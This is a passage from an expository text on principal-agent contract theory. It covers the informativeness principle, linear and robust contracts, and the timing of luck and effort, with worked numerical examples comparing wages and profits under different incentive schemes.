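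Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) report in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* that a leading textbook treats the informativeness principle as one of the few general results about moral hazard. Researchers have also used it to judge whether chief executives' pay is efficient, by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out.

### Signals about the wrong deviation

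The principle concerns small changes in effort, but the agent's most tempting deviation may be a large one. Chaigneau and colleagues illustrate this with a 1997 model by Holmström and Jean Tirole, in which a manager can pursue a sensible project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project he enjoys. The earlier example with three efforts fits this case if high effort is the sensible project, medium effort is shirking and low effort is the pet project.

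Suppose the firm records whether the manager is in the office. Whatever the result, he has full attendance with probability 0.9 if he works on either project and 0.5 if he shirks. Attendance helps the firm detect shirking, the closest alternative to the sensible project. But only the pet project tempts him under the cheapest contract, and attendance doesn't help the firm tell the two projects apart. An audit that flags him half the time when he works on the pet project, and one time in ten otherwise, is much more useful.

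| What the principal observes | Average wage for the sensible project |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 203.11 |
| Success or failure, and attendance | 203.11 |
| Success or failure, and the audit | 198.08 |
| Success or failure, attendance and the audit | 198.01 |
| The action itself | 196 |

Once the firm has the audit, evidence about attendance becomes slightly valuable. The audit lets the firm reduce the reward for success, but the smaller reward makes shirking tempting too, so the firm benefits from evidence of shirking.

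An informative signal can also have no value when effort is continuous. Chaigneau and colleagues consider effort between 0 and 1, measured by its disutility, when the principal wants an effort of 1. Besides a monotone likelihood ratio, they assume that the distribution function is concave in effort, the opposite of Rogerson's condition. The agent's best deviation is then to do nothing, so a signal that cannot distinguish an effort of 1 from 0 has no value, even if it responds to small reductions from 1.

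They therefore define a stronger requirement. A signal is globally informative about a if, for every other action a_k, the ratio f(x, s|a_k)/f(x, s|a) varies with s at some output x. This definition also applies to choices with no natural order, such as where to build a factory.

Even a globally informative signal can be worthless. In one of their examples, effort costs the agent 1 and makes all four combinations of high or low output and signal 0 or 1 equally likely. He can shirk in two ways, both of which avoid this cost and reduce the chance of high output from 1/2 to 3/8. One makes high output with signal 1 less likely, and the other does the same to high output with signal 0. Paying more for high output with signal 1 than with signal 0 would deter the first form of shirking but encourage the second equally. The two multipliers are the same, so these effects cancel in the pay formula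 and the best wage ignores the signal.

This cancellation requires an exact coincidence. With finitely many actions, outputs and signals, Chaigneau and colleagues prove that a globally informative signal has value for all but a negligible set of probabilities and effort costs, provided that a constant wage would not induce the intended action. They also show that no weaker condition on the signal is enough without restrictions on the agent's utility function. A principal who knows which deviations tempt her agent can apply a more precise test, because the signal is worthless if

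Σ_k μ_k f(x, s|a_k)/f(x, s|a)

does not vary with s at any output. The audit passes this test although it is not globally informative, since it cannot detect shirking.

An executive's contract may therefore be efficient even if it leaves out an informative signal. The 2018 working-paper version of the article adds that a floor on pay can also make informative signals worthless. For example, a signal may be informative only after results so poor that the agent would receive the floor anyway.

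## Simpler schemes and settings that avoid the difficulty

Finding out which distant deviations tempt the agent can be hard, so many economists choose a model in which none can matter. They restrict the form of pay, the agent's choices or the order of events. A few have also proved that simple pay is the best the principal can do in certain settings.

### A fixed share of output

Suppose that the agent is risk neutral, average output equals effort a, and the principal pays a salary β plus a commission α on each unit of output, so that w(x) = αx + β. The agent's expected utility is

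U(a) = αa + β − c(a).

The second derivative of U is −c″(a), which cannot be positive if the cost of effort is convex. U is therefore concave, and the effort at which c′(a) = α is the agent's true choice. Unlike utility under the threshold bonus, U cannot have a second peak. The expected commission depends only on average output, so this holds even when output is normally distributed and fails Rogerson's test.

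A similar argument covers a risk-averse agent if output is effort plus noise. For each draw of the noise, u(αx + β) is a concave function of effort, and an average of concave functions is concave.

This simplicity can be expensive. In the earlier quota example, the principal wanted an effort of 4.5, and effort cost the agent a²/2. A commission of 4.5 per unit induces that effort and leaves the agent 10.125 better off than if he did nothing. If his outside utility is 0, the principal can charge him a fee of 10.125 for the job, which reduces her average payment to 10.125. If she cannot charge a fee, she pays 20.25 on average, about twice as much as under the repaired quota scheme.

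A researcher who assumes linear pay also gives up asking what the best contract looks like. Holmström remarks in his Nobel lecture that an analysis that fixes the form of pay cannot explain why employers use different forms in different settings. In the *Lecture Slides* for his MIT course, Holmström (2016) told students that assuming linear contracts merely because one dislikes the optimal solution "would not be kosher".

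### Two levels of effort

If the agent can choose only high effort a_H or low effort a_L, a single inequality is enough to induce high effort:

∫ u(w(x)) [f(x|a_H) − f(x|a_L)] dx ≥ c(a_H) − c(a_L).

The model has no slopes to set to zero and no other actions to check, but it still has the trade-off between insurance and incentives and yields a pay formula based on likelihood ratios.

But the model rules out other deviations only by assumption. In the first example of the owner and manager, adding half effort to the list raised the average wage for full effort from 148 to 160. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, warns of a worse outcome when the agent is risk neutral and pay cannot be negative. If output also has the monotone likelihood ratio property, the cheapest contract pays only for the highest output. Suppose the principal knows of the first two actions in this table but not the third.

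| Action | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 60 | Chance of output 100 | Average output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 30 | 0 |
| High effort | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64 | 4 |
| Unforeseen action | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 40 | 3.9 |

The principal offers a bonus of 16 for an output of 100, which gives the agent 2.4 from either high or low effort, and she expects a profit of 57.6. The unforeseen action earns the bonus just as often as high effort and costs the agent slightly less, so he chooses it. Her profit falls to 33.6 because the contract pays him the same whether output is 0 or 60.

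### Effort that the agent can adjust

Mirrlees's extreme penalties depend on the agent choosing his effort once and for all. Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target and can see how sales are going. If she is far from the target near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she may delay sales until the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. Under a commission, one more sale is worth the same to her whatever she has sold so far.

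Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found conditions under which linear pay is optimal among all contracts. Their agent has constant absolute risk aversion, with utility −exp(−rm), where m is his pay minus the monetary cost of his effort. In a simple version of the model, he makes at most one sale in each period and can choose his effort each period based on earlier sales. The principal pays him at the end and can base the payment on the full record of sales.

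Money the agent has already earned, say m₀, multiplies his utility from every later plan by exp(−rm₀). This does not change how he ranks those plans, so he and the principal face the same problem in every period, and the best solution is always the same base payment plus the same bonus for a sale. Total pay is therefore linear in total sales. In the continuous-time version, the agent can continually adjust the average growth rate of output, while small random shocks move output up and down. Under the best contract he chooses a constant effort, so final output is normally distributed, as in Mirrlees's example, but the principal can now limit her search to linear contracts.

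It is then easy to find the best commission. For normally distributed income, constant absolute risk aversion makes the agent value a gamble at its average minus r/2 times its variance. If output has mean a and variance σ², the contract is worth

αa + β − c(a) − rα²σ²/2

to him. Only αa and c(a) depend on effort, so this is concave in a and he chooses c′(a) = α. The salary β only divides the gains between the two sides, so the principal picks α to maximise their total, a − c(a) − rα²σ²/2. Raising α slightly increases effort at the rate 1/c″(a), and each extra unit of effort adds 1 − α to output net of effort cost. Setting the total gain equal to the extra cost of risk gives (1 − α)/c″(a) = rασ², or

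α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″(a)).

The commission is lower when the agent is more risk averse, when output is noisier, and when his effort responds less to pay. With c(a) = a²/2, r = 2 and σ² = 1/2, the commission and effort are both 1/2. If the agent's outside option is worth 0, the principal's profit is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if she could observe effort. If the agent could choose his effort only once, she could get as close to 0.5 as she liked by using Mirrlees's penalties.

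Holmström and Milgrom argue that linear pay is optimal partly because the agent has a rich set of strategies, which lets him exploit complicated schemes. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, argues instead that it is optimal because the same problem repeats at every moment. The result's narrow assumptions support his view. Edmans and Gabaix (2011), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, list them as exponential utility, a monetary cost of effort, normal noise and continuous time. Their 2009 working paper of the same title cites a result by Holger Müller that linear pay is no longer optimal if the agent can change his effort only at fixed dates, however many there are.

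A concave problem also does not ensure that an agent with several tasks does what the principal wants. In one of Holmström's examples, measured output is e₁ + e₂, but the principal values only e₁, and e₂ is manipulation of the measure. If each activity costs the agent half its square, a commission of α makes him choose e₁ = e₂ = α. Their joint gain, α − α², is largest at α = 1/2 and falls to zero at a full commission of α = 1, even though there is no noise and the agent is risk neutral.

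### Luck before effort

Edmans and Gabaix change the order of events. In their one-period version, output is x = a + η, and the agent learns his luck η after signing the contract but before choosing his effort. Let v(x) = u(w(x)) be his utility from pay, as before, and let a* be the effort the principal wants. Once he knows η, he maximises v(a + η) − c(a). For him to choose a* whatever his luck, the slope must be zero at every η:

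v′(a* + η) = c′(a*).

The slope of v is therefore the same at every output that can occur, so v must be a straight line, v(x) = c′(a*)x + K. The wage is the amount of money that provides this utility,

w(x) = u⁻¹(c′(a*)x + K),

and the participation constraint determines K. Under this contract, the agent's utility is c′(a*)(a + η) + K − c(a). It is concave in effort and peaks at a*, so there are no distant deviations to deter.

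If luck came after effort, the zero-slope condition would require v′ to equal c′(a*) only on average over η. Many contracts satisfy that weaker condition, so the principal would have to search for the cheapest. The straight line is one of them and still induces a* under the ordinary timing, as Edmans and Gabaix point out, but it may no longer be the cheapest.

The extra cost can be small. In the earlier example of Mirrlees's penalties, where the agent had logarithmic utility and the wage for observable effort was 100, the formula makes the logarithm of the wage equal to 0.2x + K. The average wage is then 102.0, compared with 103.3 under a penalty set six standard deviations below the mean, and the wage stays between 55 and 182 about 99.7% of the time. The principal could pay less than 102.0 on average by making the penalties still rarer, but only if the agent acts before he knows his luck.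 If he sees beforehand that his luck is ordinary, he knows he won't incur the penalty and stops working.

The timing assumption fits a manager who sees the firm's cash flow before deciding how much of it to divert. Edmans and Gabaix concede in the working paper that η cannot be measurement error, so the assumption does not fit a principal who measures performance inaccurately. An agent could hardly know in advance how a supervisor would misjudge his work. Edmans and Gabaix's main defence of the assumption is that the same contract is optimal in continuous time, where effort and luck occur together.

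They also take the intended effort as given for most of the analysis. The best effort could depend on the agent's luck, but they show that if enough output is at stake relative to the agent's pay, the principal should ask for the highest productive effort in every case. That condition may hold for a chief executive, but it is less likely to hold for an ordinary employee.

### Actions the principal does not know about

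Carroll's 2015 article deals with the danger in the two-effort example, that the principal has overlooked one of the agent's actions. She knows some of his actions, but he may have any others as well, and she judges a contract by the lowest expected profit it could give her. Both are risk neutral, and pay cannot be negative.

Suppose the principal pays the agent a quarter of output in the example above. High effort then gives him 64/4 − 4 = 12. He will take another action only if it gives him at least 12, so his expected pay is always at least 12. She keeps three times as much as he receives, so she is guaranteed an expected profit of at least 36 without knowing what else he might do.

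For a general share α, and a known action with mean output m and cost c, the same reasoning guarantees her

((1 − α)/α)(αm − c) = (1 − α)(m − c/α).

This is largest when α = √(c/m), where it equals (√m − √c)². For high effort, the best share is √(4/64) = 1/4, which gives her 36. Low effort costs nothing and would guarantee her 30 with no pay, so she prefers to offer the quarter share.

Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The proof replaces an arbitrary contract with a linear contract that does at least as well. The bonus of 16 for an output of 100 can serve as an example. On a graph of pay against output, this contract is the points (0, 0), (60, 0) and (100, 16), and the average output and pay from any action lie somewhere in the triangle between them. The agent can get 2.4 from a known action, so only points with average pay of at least 2.4 are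 possible. The worst of these for the principal is (15, 2.4), where an action produces 100 with probability 0.15 and otherwise nothing, and her profit is 12.6.

The line along the edge of the triangle through that point is the contract w(x) = 0.16x, which pays at least as much as the bonus contract at every output. The agent's payoff from his best known action therefore cannot fall, and here it rises from 2.4 to 6.24. Because her profit under this contract is proportional to his pay, her guarantee rises to 32.8. For other contracts, the line may include a fixed payment. Removing it raises her guarantee further without changing the agent's choice.

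| Contract | Profit if only the two known actions exist | Profit if the unforeseen action also exists | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 16 for an output of 100 | 57.6 | 33.6 | 12.6 |
| 11.8% of output, the smallest share that induces high effort | 56.5 | 56.5 | 26.5 |
| 16% of output | 53.8 | 53.8 | 32.8 |
| 25% of output | 48 | 48 | 36 |

The principal earns 9.6 less with the guarantee if her list of actions was complete. The table also shows why Carroll warns researchers not to cite his theorem when they assume full knowledge of the agent's actions and then allow only linear pay. The best share under full knowledge, 11.8% here, generally differs from the share with the best guarantee.

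The theorem depends on the floor on pay. Without it, the principal could sell the agent the output for 60, the whole gain from high effort, and be certain of receiving that amount. The theorem also depends on a wide range of possible unknown actions. If the principal knew that every unknown action closely resembled a known one, the worst case might be less severe and another contract might be better. Linear pay is still optimal if she knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. If the minimum cost also depends on the variance of output, the best contract may be quadratic.

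The worst-case criterion is harder to defend, because it gives no weight to how likely an unknown action is. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, show that even a principal who accepts the criterion can do better than any single contract by choosing at random among linear contracts that give the agent different shares. The improvement can be arbitrarily large, but only if the set of possible actions is fixed before the draw. If the worst case can depend on the contract drawn, Carroll's single share is again the best she can do.

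### What the principal has to know

These approaches require different knowledge about the agent.

| Approach | What the principal must know | What she can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pay by assumption, risk-neutral agent | His marginal cost of effort and how effort changes average output | The distribution of luck |
| Two effort levels | His utility function, both costs, the odds of every output under both efforts, and that he has no other action | Nothing in the standard model |
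| Continuous adjustment of effort | His risk aversion, his cost of effort and the variance of output | His outside option, except to set the salary |
| Luck before effort | His utility of money, his marginal cost at the intended effort, and that he sees his luck first | The distribution of luck and his outside option, except to set K |
| Unknown actions | The average output and cost of at least one worthwhile action | Everything else he can do |

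Mistakes in this knowledge also have different consequences. Suppose a risk-neutral agent receives a commission α and effort costs him ka²/2, so he chooses effort α/k. If k is 10% higher than the principal believed, his effort is about 9% lower than she planned. In Grossman and Hart's problem with three efforts, by contrast, an error of 0.01 in one probability made the agent give up high effort, because the cheapest contract left no margin of safety.
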